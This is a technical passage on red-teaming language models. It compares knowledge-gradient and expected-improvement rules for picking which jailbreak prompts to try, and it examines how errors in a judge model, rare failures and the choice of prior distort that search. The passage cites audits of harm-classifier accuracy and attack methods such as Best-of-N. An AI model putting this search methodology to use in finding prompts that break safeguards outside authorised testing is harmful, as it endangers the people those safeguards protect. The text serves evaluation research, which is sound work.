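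Frazier reports that KG's advantage over EI is small when observations are exact and can be substantial when they are noisy. Frazier and Wang describe tests from the 2009 paper in which KG found good options with fewer evaluations than EI on noise-free problems, and with fewer than *sequential kriging optimization* on noisy ones. Huang, Allen and colleagues devised augmented EI for sequential kriging optimization. The noise in these comparisons was mostly normal, which favors KG because its formula assumes normal noise.

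### When prompts resemble one another

With a Gaussian process, a score for one prompt also moves the means of its relatives. If the team tries x, the new mean of any prompt x′ will be

μ(x′) + σ̃(x′, x) u, with σ̃(x′, x) = kₙ(x′, x) / √(σ²(x) + λ²)

where kₙ(x′, x) is the covariance between the two prompts' values given the scores so far. The same random number u appears for every prompt, so a single score shifts all the means together, each by its own amount. On a graph with u along the bottom, each prompt's new mean is a straight line, and the team will hand in whichever prompt has the highest line at the u that occurs.

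This gives an exact formula for KG. Discard every line that is never the highest, sort the rest by slope as b₁ < b₂ < …, and let cᵢ be the value of u at which line i crosses line i + 1. Then

KG(x) = Σ (bᵢ₊₁ − bᵢ) f(−|cᵢ|)

If the prompts are unrelated, only two lines matter, a flat one for the best of the other prompts and a sloping one for x, so the sum reduces to σ̃ f(ζ).

Trying one prompt can now be worthwhile because of what its score shows about another. Suppose the example also includes a prompt D, an untried rewording of B with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and the noise is 0.1. D's KG would be 0.012 if it were unrelated to B, but it is 0.021 if their correlation is 0.8. A good score for D raises B's mean 80% as much as D's own, and B's mean starts 0.10 closer to the highest mean. Almost all of D's KG therefore comes from the chance that the team will end up handing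 in B. D's EI is 0.017 in either case, because EI counts only improvement from the prompt under test.

Correlation can also make a try less valuable. If C were a rewording of A, with a correlation of 0.8, a good score for C would also raise A's mean, so C would be less likely to overtake it. C's KG would fall from 0.023 to 0.012 at the lower noise level. At the higher level it would fall from 0.0027 to 0.0008, below B's 0.0015, and the search would go back to B. So KG steers the search away from close variants of the incumbent, because their scores seldom change which prompt is best. A search for many different failures should also avoid such variants, though for a different reason.

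All of this depends on the surrogate's correlations. If similar wordings don't fail at similar rates, the value KG assigns to D has no basis. EI also depends on the correlations, because they shape the surrogate's means and standard deviations, but KG uses them again to predict what trying a prompt will reveal. In the same way, KG can value a cheaper, less reliable measurement, such as a verdict from a weaker judge.

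### Computing it

Frazier describes a simulation method that is conceptually simpler than the exact formula. He writes it for exact observations, and the version below adds the noise to step 2:

1. Record the highest posterior mean in the pool.
2. Draw a possible score for x from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² + λ².
3. Update every prompt's mean as though x had received that score.
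4. Find the highest new mean and subtract the one recorded in step 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and average the differences.

Frazier suggests 1,000 repetitions. For B, with noise of 0.1, that would give an estimate of 0.032 with a standard error of about 0.002, accurate enough to rank B above C. Simulation works badly when a try is very unlikely to change the team's choice. If the chance is one in 10,000, a simulation of 1,000 scores will miss the change 90% of the time, and the estimate will be zero. The exact formula doesn't have this problem, although its result can still round to zero for the same reason as EI.

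The size of the pool is a bigger obstacle. Each simulated score requires updating the mean for every prompt, and the search needs a KG value for every candidate. With 1,000 simulated scores per candidate, Lee and colleagues' smallest pool, of 63,000 utterances, would require about 4 trillion updates before each try. A pool of a million would require 10¹⁵. The exact formula avoids repeated simulation but still needs a covariance for every pair of prompts. For a million prompts, the full table has a trillion entries and takes up about 8 terabytes in double precision. Frazier and Wang (2015) considered the exact method typically infeasible above 10,000 options.

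In 2016, Wu and Frazier found a faster method for continuous search spaces. It simulates a score, finds the option that would then have the highest mean, and calculates how that mean would change if the tested option moved slightly. Averaging this change over many simulated scores gives the slope of KG, which the software can use to move towards options with higher KG. Frazier suggests starting from 10 random points and taking 100 steps from each. The method can also choose several tests to run in parallel. However, a prompt pool is a list, so KG has no slope there for the software to use.

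Scott's restriction to tried prompts is more useful here because it shortens the calculation and matches what a red team can report. After 1,000 tries, each candidate requires about 1,000 lines instead of a million. Frazier and Wang say that a similar version stays tractable as the number of options grows and still performs well. A red team could also compute KG only for a shortlist, such as the few thousand prompts with the highest EI. The shortlist would miss some prompts like D, which are worth trying mainly for what they reveal about other prompts.

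### What the proofs cover

The guarantees for KG assume that beliefs and noise are normal and that the searcher knows the noise variance. With one try left, KG is optimal by definition, because it chooses the try that gives the highest expected value for the prompt the team hands in.

The *Online Supplement to "The Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Correlated Normal Beliefs"* (Frazier, Powell and Dayanik) states that the gap between the knowledge gradient and the best possible policy narrows to zero as the number of tries goes to infinity, so the search eventually finds the best option. This is a weak guarantee, because a search that tries every option equally often will also find the best one eventually, as *Improving the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* (Yang, Gao and Ho, 2023) points out. The guarantee also holds only in the limit, and a red team with 20,000 tries and a million prompts is far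 from it.

With two unrelated options, KG is optimal for any number of tries. The gap between the two means is the same whichever option the team tests, so KG picks the one with the larger σ̃, whose variance will fall more. This reduction doesn't depend on the scores, and it shrinks each time the team repeats an option. Taking the largest reduction at each step therefore gives the largest total reduction, and looking further ahead can't improve on it. With three or more options this argument fails, because the most informative try may be on an option that is unlikely to be the best.

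For the remaining cases there is a bound on how much KG can lose, which follows from a short argument. A policy's total gain over N tries is the sum of its gains from each try. KG's first try gains at least as much as the best policy's first try, and KG's later tries can't lose anything on average. So the best policy can be ahead only by what it gains on its other N − 1 tries. With unrelated prompts, each of those gains at most 0.4σ̃, because f(ζ) peaks at 0.399 when ζ is zero. Hence

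KG's shortfall ≤ 0.399 × (the largest possible sum of σ̃ over N − 1 tries)

With one try left, the bound is correctly zero. In the three-prompt example, with two tries left and noise of 0.1, it is 0.071, more than twice KG's value for B. With 50 tries and a large pool of fresh prompts, each with a standard deviation of 0.20, it is about 3.5. No prompt can score above 1, so the bound is uninformative for a realistic budget.

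KG may do much better than the bound suggests. Frazier cites experiments by Cashore and colleagues in which KG came within 98% of the optimal policy on problems where that policy can be computed. The aim in those problems is to decide whether each option lies above or below a threshold, which is easier to plan for than finding the single best option. Nobody can compute the optimal policy for a large prompt pool, so nobody knows how far KG falls short there.

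### Too few tries for the leader

For unrelated options with normal noise, the chance that the final choice is wrong falls roughly as exp(−Γn) as the number of tries n grows, so a better policy has a larger Γ. Yang and colleagues prove that KG's Γ is generally smaller than the best possible.

In a long search, KG divides its tries according to each prompt's gap, the distance between its mean and the best mean among the others. Once a prompt has had nᵢ tries, its σ̃ is about λ/nᵢ, and its KG shrinks roughly as exp(−(gap × nᵢ/λ)²/2). The search always tries the prompt with the highest KG, so if the noise is the same everywhere, it ends up keeping gap × nᵢ equal across the pool. A prompt half as far from the lead gets twice as many tries. The leader's own gap is its distance to the runner-up, so the leader gets only as many tries as the runner-up. But the team compares every other prompt with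 the leader, so an error in the leader's mean affects all of those comparisons.

The number of extra tries KG needs compared with the best division depends on the pool. If one prompt has a true value of 0.50 and 99 others are at 0.40, KG eventually gives each prompt 1% of the tries. The best division, by Yang and colleagues' formula, gives the top prompt about 9% and each of the others about 0.9%. KG would need two-thirds more tries to make a wrong choice equally unlikely. If A, B and C had true values equal to their current means, KG would give A and C about 48% each and B about 5%, while the best division would give B only 0.25%. KG would then need only 5% more tries, because almost all the difficulty is in separating A from C.

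EI errs in the opposite direction, as in the earlier example where the search kept retrying A and neglected C. Yang and colleagues consider EI's fault easier to fix. EI needs only a rule that limits the leading prompt's share of tries, because it already divides the rest correctly among the other prompts, whereas KG gets those shares wrong too.

Their replacement, *improved KG* (iKG), also looks one try ahead but has a different goal. It rewards the team for handing in the best option and gives nothing for any other, however close. The chance of a mistake has no simple formula, so iKG adds up a rough estimate for each rival i of the chance that it is really better than the current leader L:

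exp(−(μᵢ − μ_L)² / (2(σᵢ² + σ_L²)))

iKG then chooses the prompt whose test is expected to reduce the sum the most. Testing a rival reduces only that rival's term, whereas testing the leader reduces every term, so iKG tests the leader more often. Yang and colleagues prove that iKG reaches the largest possible Γ.

The proof applies in the limit of a long search, and the algorithm starts by testing every option, which is impossible with 20,000 tries and a million prompts. iKG's goal may not suit a red team either. If the two worst prompts make the model fail 60% and 55% of the time, a team that reports the second has lost very little, but iKG's reward counts this as a complete failure. KG counts the loss as 0.05, which seems closer to what a developer would care about. An all-or-nothing reward makes more sense when the team must name the worst prompt exactly.

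Yang and colleagues also adapt iKG to find every option within a set distance of the best, or every option that meets fixed requirements. They argue that KG is hard to extend in this way. Experiments by Cashore and colleagues suggest that this is less difficult for fixed thresholds, because a version of KG came close to optimal on that problem when its reward counted correct classifications instead of the highest mean.

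## How do a judge's mistakes mislead the search?

Expected improvement and the knowledge gradient both treat a score as the truth plus random noise, but many of a judge's mistakes are systematic. A judge may keep flagging harmless answers on one subject, or miss failures whenever the target model writes them as a story. A search that uses either formula then looks for the prompts the judge flags most often, which may not be the ones on which the target model fails most often.

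### The flag rate can put prompts in the wrong order

The earlier formula for how often the judge flags a prompt is easier to interpret after a rearrangement:

q(x) = a(x) + (s(x) − a(x)) p(x)

Here the flag rate q(x) is the chance that the judge flags an answer to prompt x. Even if the model never fails on x, the judge flags its answers at the false-positive rate a(x). Each percentage point of failure probability raises the flag rate by s(x) − a(x) percentage points. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation to test whether a model's overall failure rate is below a limit.

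If every prompt has the same a and s, and s is larger than a, the judge's mistakes don't change the ranking of prompts, because a higher failure probability always means a higher flag rate. But the mistakes multiply the differences between prompts by s − a, and smaller differences take more tries to detect. Suppose the model fails on one prompt 60% of the time and on another 55% of the time. With s = 0.90 and a = 0.02, the flag rates differ by 4.4 percentage points, and the team needs about 1,000 tries on each prompt before the gap is twice its standard error. With s = 0.60 and a = 0.40, the gap is one point and the team needs about 20,000 tries on each.

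When the judge's error rates vary from prompt to prompt, the ranking of the prompts can reverse. Suppose one prompt asks for help with a fraud, and the judge scores the answers accurately. Another asks about a household poison, and the judge often mistakes first-aid advice for a failure.

| Prompt | Failure probability p | False-positive rate a | Sensitivity s | Flag rate q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
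| Fraud | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Poison | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.38 |

The model fails on the fraud prompt six times as often as on the poison prompt, but the judge flags the poison prompt more often. With these numbers, the judge ranks the two prompts in the wrong order once its false-positive rate on the poison prompt exceeds about 25%.

Rates that high do occur, and they depend on the kind of answer. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) asked three small language models whether answers complied with harmful requests, and compared the verdicts with human labels. A Gemma model flagged as compliant 38% of generic refusals, 23% of refusals that addressed the specific request, and no incoherent answers. A Qwen model with the same instructions flagged only 3% of the generic refusals.

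A judge's sensitivity can also vary with the style of the attack. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave the same answers to eight judges and sorted the results by attack style. When the attack asked for a story, Qwen3-8B flagged 2 of the 26 answers that a stronger reference judge had marked as compliant. When the attack opened with examples of compliance, it flagged 8 of 10. These are only rough estimates of sensitivity, because the counts are small and the reference was another model. At those rates, a story prompt with a failure probability of 0.60 would have a flag rate of about 0.05, lower than the 0.08 for a prompt that opens with examples and has a failure probability of 0.10.

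A judge's error rate can vary between conditions without changing their ranking. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) compares four experimental conditions, and a human annotator checked 250 of the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with the annotator better in some conditions than in others, but switching to human labels moved the estimated success rates by at most about 7 points and reversed none of the main comparisons. Errors of that size can leave the ranking intact when the true differences are large. But the leading prompts in a search have similar scores, so a few points are often enough to change which one ranks first.

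### Both formulas pursue the flag rate

The surrogate learns only from the judge's scores, so its posterior mean for a prompt estimates q(x), not p(x). EI and KG both use these estimates, so they favor prompts with high flag rates. KG's more careful treatment of noise doesn't help here, because its noise term covers only variation from one score to the next.

Suppose the surrogate treats the fraud and poison prompts as unrelated, with the prior used earlier (a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20). After 100 tries on each, with flags at the expected rates, the posterior means are about 0.27 for fraud and 0.36 for poison, so the poison prompt is now the incumbent. Another try on the fraud prompt has an EI of about 0.0005, compared with 0.009 for an untried prompt, and a KG of effectively zero. The search will therefore not return to the fraud prompt, even though it is the better find.

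More repeats make this worse. The table shows how often each prompt would have more flags than the other after equal numbers of tries, with ties making up the rest:

| Tries on each prompt | Fraud ahead | Poison ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 58% |
| 100 | 7% | 91% |
| 400 | 0.2% | 99.7% |

After 10 tries, the fraud prompt still has a fair chance of leading by luck. After 400 tries, it has almost no chance, so the team will almost certainly hand in the wrong prompt.

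*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect with judges that pick the better of two answers. The task was to find the best 5 of 30 answers of known quality, half of them padded with impressive but empty elaboration. Counting wins with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge recovered only half of the true top five. More comparisons did not help, because the counts converged on a ranking based partly on elaboration. The bias was strong in several cheap judges and absent in frontier ones, so it is a greater concern for a red team that uses a small judge to save money.

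### Independent and persistent errors

Besides independence and equal variance, the standard formulas assume that the noise in a score averages zero. A judge's score breaks that assumption, because it has an extra term:

score = p(x) + b(x) + ε, with b(x) = a(x)(1 − p(x)) − (1 − s(x)) p(x)

The random part ε averages out over repeated tries, but the bias b(x) remains. This bias is the false flags minus the missed failures, which is −0.02 for the fraud prompt and +0.33 for the poison prompt.

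Bin Safi's data contain both random and consistent errors. The reference judge scored each of 900 answers three times, and its verdicts disagreed on 12.1% of the answers. These errors largely canceled, so the share it marked as compliant stayed between 16.6% and 17.0% on every pass. Three smaller judges marked only 1.0%, 1.7% and 7.1% of the same answers as compliant. They consistently mislabeled compliant answers as evasive, so taking the majority of three verdicts changed each judge's count of compliant answers by at most three.

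High agreement with another judge can hide a persistent error of this kind. On a second set of 900 answers, Llama-3.1-8B labeled no answers compliant, yet it agreed with the reference judge 78% of the time because most of the answers were refusals. The reference judge probably missed some compliant answers too. Human annotators rated a sample from each set, and their ratings gave weighted compliance estimates of 27% and 28%, compared with 17% and 15% for the reference judge on the same samples.

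Persistent error puts a floor under what a team can learn from repeats. Suppose that b(x) averages zero across prompts but has a standard deviation of 0.15, and that the failure probability has a prior standard deviation of 0.20. Even with unlimited tries on one prompt, the uncertainty about its failure probability can't fall below

0.20 × 0.15 / √(0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.12

A surrogate that assumes independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 would have a standard deviation of only 0.01 for its estimate after 100 tries. EI and KG use that figure, so they give little value to further tries even though the actual uncertainty is still large.

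The Gaussian process then spreads the error to similar prompts. A false flag on one poison prompt raises the predicted means of the others, so the search tries those next. The judge falsely flags them too, which seems to confirm the pattern. Twenty of these flags may contain little more information than one, because they all come from the same mistake.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, checked for the same distortion when measuring whether pairs of small models fail on the same prompts. They worried that a judge would repeat its errors on near-identical answers and so exaggerate the similarity between models. Two of them labeled 1,200 answers by hand for comparison. Failures were more strongly correlated between models that shared a pretraining run than between models that didn't, by 0.203 using the judge's labels and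 0.156 using the human labels. The 95% interval for the human figure is 0.036 to 0.294, which includes the judge's figure, so this is only weak evidence that the judge exaggerated the similarity.

### How accurate are the judges?

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit from March 2026, gives the harshest assessment. The auditors ran five attack methods against four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. People rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the auditors counted a rating of 3 or more as harmful. They compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier.

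Much of the analysis uses a subset of 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text, or 53% according to a figure caption. Accuracy also depended on the source of the answers. On requests with no attack, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

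Changing the cutoff between "harmful" and "harmless" wouldn't have made the judges reliable. The auditors checked this with *AUROC*, the chance that a judge gives a random harmful answer a higher score than a random harmless one. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. JailJudge's AUROC on answers from Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

Combining judges did not solve the problem either. The judges' average scores showed no clear relation to the human ratings, and on several requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. In another test, the auditors gave the remaining judge only answers that all the other judges had misjudged. Three judges with overall accuracies of 51% to 59% fell to between 17% and 30% on these answers. Their accuracy would not have fallen so far if their errors were independent, so a majority vote among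 these judges mostly repeats a shared mistake.

The audit also multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that were truly harmful. Best-of-N, an attack that sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request, had the highest success rate in one comparison before this correction and the lowest after it. The correction accounts for false flags but not for missed failures, because nobody labeled the answers that the judge passed.

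That gap in the labels is also the audit's main limitation. People saw only answers that a separate judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The auditors did this to save labeling time, since most attack attempts end in an obvious refusal. So every harmless answer in the sample was one that this judge had wrongly flagged, and near-chance accuracy on such answers is weak evidence of how a judge performs on ordinary ones. For example, a judge that is right on 99% of 9,000 obvious refusals and 55% of 1,000 answers like those in the audit has an overall accuracy of about 95%.

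The paper also contradicts itself about how many flagged answers were harmful. It gives 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the sample and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The percentages are probably swapped, because the paper says that the number of answers decreases as the rating rises from 1 to 5. Ratings 1 and 2, the harmless ones, must then cover at least 40% of the answers, so they can't make up only 22%. If the percentages are swapped, about four in five of the labeled flags were false.

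### Why other studies find better judges

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labeled answers and found much higher accuracy. The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It was right 92.3% of the time on one set and 95.2% on the other, with false-positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT's rubric, a set of grading instructions for a language model, was right 89.5% and 93.0% of the time. HarmBench's classifier, which was close to guessing in the audit, was right 88.3% of the time on the first set.

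If 3% of answers are harmful and a judge is right 90% of the time on harmful and harmless answers alike, only about 22% of the answers it flags are harmful. A filter like StrongREJECT can therefore be accurate overall and still produce mostly false flags.

This doesn't explain why the other judges did so badly on the answers that StrongREJECT had flagged. If their errors had been independent of StrongREJECT's, they should have kept most of their usual accuracy. Shared mistakes are one likely reason for the drop. The target models, attacks and definitions of harm also differed, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed.

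An accuracy figure also depends on which answers people labeled. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals, agreed with the human consensus on 96.3% of answers. That figure excludes the roughly 11% of answers on which the annotators disagreed. The prompts came from XSTest, which was designed mainly to find models that refuse harmless requests. WildGuard may do worse on borderline answers and answers to jailbreak prompts.

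The audit's sample may be more relevant to a search than these accuracy figures, despite how it was selected. A search keeps returning to prompts with high scores, so its incumbent nearly always comes from the flagged answers. Even a judge that scores every refusal correctly can therefore lead the search to the wrong prompt.

The choice of judge also affects which prompts an attack tries. Davis and colleagues ran several published attacks, using the judge both to guide the attack and to score its results. One attack's reported success rate was 6% with Qwen as the judge, 10% with a Ministral model and 88% with Gemma. Each figure comes from a separate run, so the gap reflects differences in both the scoring and the prompts tried, as it would for a red team.

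### False flags when failures are rare

Even a good judge produces mostly false flags if failures are rare enough. Suppose 0.5% of 10,000 answers are failures, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. On average, it will correctly flag 45 of the 50 failures and wrongly flag 199 of the other 9,950 answers.

| | True failures | Acceptable answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
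| Flagged | 45 | 199 | 244 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,751 | 9,756 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The precision is 45/244, or about 18%. Catching every failure would raise it only to 20%, because few failures are left to catch. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.2% would raise it to 69%.

A judge's precision therefore falls below its published value in a pool with a smaller share of failures. Mu's figures for JADES imply a sensitivity of about 92% and a precision of 87% on the second set, where 22% of the answers were successful jailbreaks. With the same error rates and 0.5% failures, the precision would be about 11%. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for audio models, reports a judge that made 43 false flags and 3 misses on 500 answers. Its precision was 81% in that sample but would be about 3.5% at 0.5% failures.

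Repeated sampling creates a related problem. If the judge's false-positive rate is 1%, the chance of at least one flag among 100 acceptable answers is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

If a judge has a false-positive rate of 1%, a red team that counts a prompt as broken after a single flag will wrongly count about 63% of harmless prompts as broken when it tries each one 100 times. With 10,000 tries, the number Best-of-N allows, a false-positive rate of 0.01% gives the same result. Both figures assume that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge instead tends to repeat its errors on the same prompt, some prompts may never be falsely flagged while others are flagged almost every time.

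The audit recommends collecting several flags for each request before counting an attack as successful. This helps if at least some of the flags are likely to be genuine. It doesn't help with the poison prompt, where the judge flags about a third of harmless answers, so a patient team can collect as many flags as it likes.

Another option is a stricter judge, such as the one Davis and colleagues built, which is given only the answer and must reconstruct the request it would satisfy. Another model call then compares the reconstruction with decoy requests, and the answer counts as a failure only if the reconstruction matches the original request in most comparisons. This judge flagged almost no refusals, with an average error of about 1% or less on each type, but it also missed many real failures. Its average error on substantive harmful answers was 43%, compared with 62% when the same models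 were asked directly.

When failures are rare, accepting more misses in exchange for fewer false positives can be worthwhile. In the example above, a judge with a sensitivity of only 50% but a false-positive rate of 0.2% would have a precision of 56%, three times that of the more sensitive judge. But if the stricter judge nearly always misses one kind of failure, the surrogate will predict that the prompts that cause it are safe, and the search will stop trying them.

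### Modeling the failure probability behind the verdicts

The repair is to stop treating the verdict as a noisy measurement of p(x). The surrogate should instead describe p(x) as a hidden quantity, which the search sees only through the judge's error rates:

1. Put the Gaussian process on a transformed scale, such as the log-odds of failure, so that p(x) always lies between 0 and 1.
2. Sort answers into kinds on which the judge behaves similarly, such as medical advice or fiction, and give each kind its own a and s, with uncertainty about both.
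3. After each try, update the beliefs with Bayes' rule, using q(x) as the probability of a flag and 1 − q(x) as the probability of no flag.
4. Compute EI or KG from the resulting beliefs about p(x).

Suppose the team thinks a prompt's failure probability is either 0.30 or 0.05, with equal odds. If the judge has a false-positive rate of 2% on this kind of answer, one flag raises the chance of the higher value from 50% to 82%. If the false-positive rate is 35%, one flag raises it only to 58%. KG then assigns less value to verdicts on subjects where the judge is unreliable. However, the beliefs are no longer normally distributed, so the simple formulas for EI and KG no longer apply, and the software has to approximate or simulate their values.

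The repair also needs information that the flags don't contain. A prompt's flag rate depends on three unknowns, so different combinations can produce the same rate. The poison prompt's flag rate of 0.38 fits a failure probability of 0.05 with a false-positive rate of 35% and a failure probability of 0.41 with a false-positive rate of 2% equally well. Collecting more flags can't distinguish between them. Xu and colleagues proved a similar result for judges that compare answers. When they tried to separate quality from the judge's preference for elaboration, 26 times as many comparisons gave them no more information about the split. The apparent correction came entirely from their modeling assumptions.

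If the team knows the error rates, it can reverse the formula directly:

p(x) = (q(x) − a(x)) / (s(x) − a(x))

This gives 0.30 for the fraud prompt and 0.05 for the poison prompt, which is the right order. If we used the same a and s for both prompts, the poison prompt would stay on top, because the corrected figure rises with the flag rate whenever s exceeds a. Correcting every score with the judge's average error rates therefore does not fix the ranking.

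Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using the same judge error rates for two models can mislead a comparison between them. On biology questions, one judge's s − a was 0.09 for answers from one model and 0.38 for answers from the other. In one such comparison, correcting both models with the same rates gave a confident result in the wrong direction. The problem grows as s − a shrinks, because the correction divides by s − a.

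Human labels can supply the missing error rates, but the team needs labeled acceptable answers to estimate how often the judge raises false flags, and labeled true failures to estimate how often it misses. It needs both for each kind of answer on which the judge might behave differently. For the poison prompt, 100 labeled acceptable answers would give an estimate of the false-positive rate with a standard error of about 5 points. The resulting error in the failure probability would be about 8 points, which is enough to put the prompt below the fraud prompt.

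Sensitivity is harder to measure. In the base-rate example, the 5 missed failures are scattered among 9,756 unflagged answers, so a person would have to read almost 2,000 of them, on average, to find one. Labeling only flagged answers, as the audit did, measures precision but leaves sensitivity unknown. The team can label a larger share of some groups of answers than of others, as long as it chooses at random within each group and weights the results to correct for the unequal shares. Bin Safi did this, but the estimates became less certain, and 99 rated answers from one set gave only as much information as 59 from a simple random sample.

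Randomly selecting the cases that humans check protects against errors that the judges share. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tests this in simulations where every judge fails in the same way on about 8% of the cases. Estimates based on randomized human checks remained valid because their validity depends on how the team picks the cases, not on the judges' accuracy. The method estimates an overall rate, so it does not by itself supply the separate error rates that a search needs.

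The labeled answers should also come from the model and the attacks under test, since the audit found that a judge's accuracy changes with both. Human labels contain errors too. The annotators in Bin Safi's study agreed on 85% of the shared answers from one set and 79% from the other, so a red team needs a written rule for borderline answers before it measures the judge against human labels. Once the search's statistical model includes separate error rates for the judge and for people, the team can use KG to estimate the value of a human label as well as of another try, and weigh the label's value against the cost of a person's time.

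## What happens to the two policies when failures are rare?

Rare failures cause problems for both policies even if the judge never makes a mistake. If the model fails on a prompt 1% of the time, 99 tries out of 100 give the same result as they would on a perfectly safe prompt. One more result therefore seldom changes what a team would report, and the knowledge gradient (KG) measures only the value of such changes. Expected improvement (EI) stays positive, but its ranking of the prompts can become almost independent of what the team has learned. To separate these effects from the judge's errors, the examples below assume a perfect judge unless they give its error rates.

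### The knowledge gradient for yes-or-no results

A normal distribution is a poor description of a failure probability, which can't go below 0 or above 1. The usual replacement is the *beta distribution*, written Beta(α, β), which acts as though the team had already seen α flags and β clean answers. Neither number has to be whole. The mean is α/(α + β), a flag adds 1 to α, and a clean answer adds 1 to β. So after one more try, the mean can take only two values:

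after a flag: (α + 1)/(α + β + 1)

after a clean answer: α/(α + β + 1)

Powell and Ryzhov (2018), in *Optimal Learning*, give the resulting formula for KG. Let μ be the prompt's mean and m the highest mean among the other prompts. If the prompt trails, only a flag can change the team's choice:

KG(x) = μ × max((α + 1)/(α + β + 1) − m, 0)

If the prompt leads, only a clean answer can:

KG(x) = (1 − μ) × max(m − α/(α + β + 1), 0)

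With normal beliefs, KG is always positive, because a score could in theory be high enough to put any prompt on top. When the judge returns only a flag or no flag, a single flag can raise a prompt's mean only so far, and KG is exactly zero if neither result would change which prompt is chosen.

Suppose the belief about the incumbent is Beta(3, 7), and the belief about each untried prompt has a mean of 0.01. The table shows two possible beliefs with that mean.

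| Prompt | Belief | Mean | Mean after a flag | KG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | Beta(3, 7) | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Untried, first version | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Untried, second version | Beta(0.02, 1.98) | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.0004 |

In the first version, one flag raises an untried prompt's estimate only to 0.10, well below the incumbent's 0.30, and one clean answer lowers the incumbent's estimate only to 0.27. Every KG value in the pool is therefore zero, so the rule cannot rank the million prompts. An untried prompt would need five flags in a row to take the lead, and the chance of that is about 1 in 80,000.

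Under Beta(0.1, 9.9), about one prompt in 1,000 has a failure probability above 0.30, so a pool of 63,000 should contain about 60 prompts that fail more often than the incumbent. The search isn't over despite the zeros, but KG doesn't help find these prompts.

KG values can also fall to zero very early. If all prompts start at Beta(0.1, 9.9), the first flag raises that prompt's mean to 0.10. A first flag on any other prompt would only tie with it, so KG is zero for the whole pool after a single flag. Powell and Ryzhov give an example with five medical treatments in which all five KG values are zero. One treatment has 268 successes and 34 failures, and another has 2 successes and 11 failures. They point out that the second treatment may just have been unlucky, and that several hundred more trials might show it to be the better one. KG can't reflect this possibility because it is calculated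 from the outcome of only one more trial.

EI doesn't have this problem, because it is calculated as if a try would reveal a prompt's true value. With "best" at 0.30, an untried prompt in the first version has an EI of about 0.00006. The incumbent's own EI is 0.056, roughly a thousand times higher, so a search that allows repeats would keep retrying it. If the incumbent went on failing 30% of the time, its EI would take about ten million tries to fall to the level of an untried prompt. A search that forbids repeats would move on, but the untried prompts would all have the same EI, so it would have no basis for choosing among them.

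### What the two priors say about clustering

Both priors put the average failure probability at 1%. After one flag, the mean, which is also the chance that a prompt that has failed once will fail on its next try, is 10% under Beta(0.1, 9.9) and 34% under Beta(0.02, 1.98). The chance is higher under the second prior because it concentrates failures in fewer prompts. About one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above 0.30 under that prior, ten times as many as under the first.

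A red team can measure which is closer to the truth. It tries a random sample of prompts once, then retries the ones that failed. If μ is the share that failed the first time and r is the share of those that failed again, the matching prior has

α + β = (1 − r)/(r − μ), with α = μ(α + β)

Setting μ = 0.01 and r = 0.34 gives α + β = 2, which matches the second prior. People should label the answers in this exercise, because a judge that repeats its mistakes would make failures look more clustered than they are.

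The choice of prior matters much more when failures are rare than when they are common. Teams often choose a prior by its mean alone, but in this example the mean doesn't determine whether a try has any value. Even with the clustered prior, KG is zero again for every untried prompt once the incumbent's mean passes 0.34, because one flag is no longer enough to raise an untried prompt's mean above the incumbent's.

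### Dominated choices

KG can also prefer the wrong option. Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook (2016), in *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy*, call an option *dominated* if another has a higher mean and less data behind it. KG sometimes picks the dominated option, even though the other looks better now and leaves more to learn.

Suppose the belief about one prompt is Beta(1, 9), with a mean of 0.100, and the belief about a second is Beta(1, 10), with a mean of 0.091. A clean answer on the first prompt lowers its mean to 0.091, which ties with the second, so the first prompt's KG is zero. A flag on the second prompt raises its mean to 0.167, which is 0.067 above the first, so the second prompt's KG is 0.091 × 0.067 = 0.006. KG picks the second prompt, although the team has more data on it and it looks slightly less likely to fail.

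This happens because KG counts only downward moves for the leader and only upward moves for everyone else. When means are small, upward moves are much larger than downward ones. At a mean of 0.01, a flag raises the mean 99 times as far as a clean answer lowers it. KG therefore credits the trailing prompt for its large possible rise but gives the leader almost no credit for its small possible fall.

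Edwards and colleagues studied *multi-armed bandits*, problems in which every result counts as a reward, not just the final choice. There, the rule multiplies each option's KG by a weight for the future and adds it to the option's mean. In the example above, the rule makes the dominated choice when the future counts more than 1.5 times as much as the next result.

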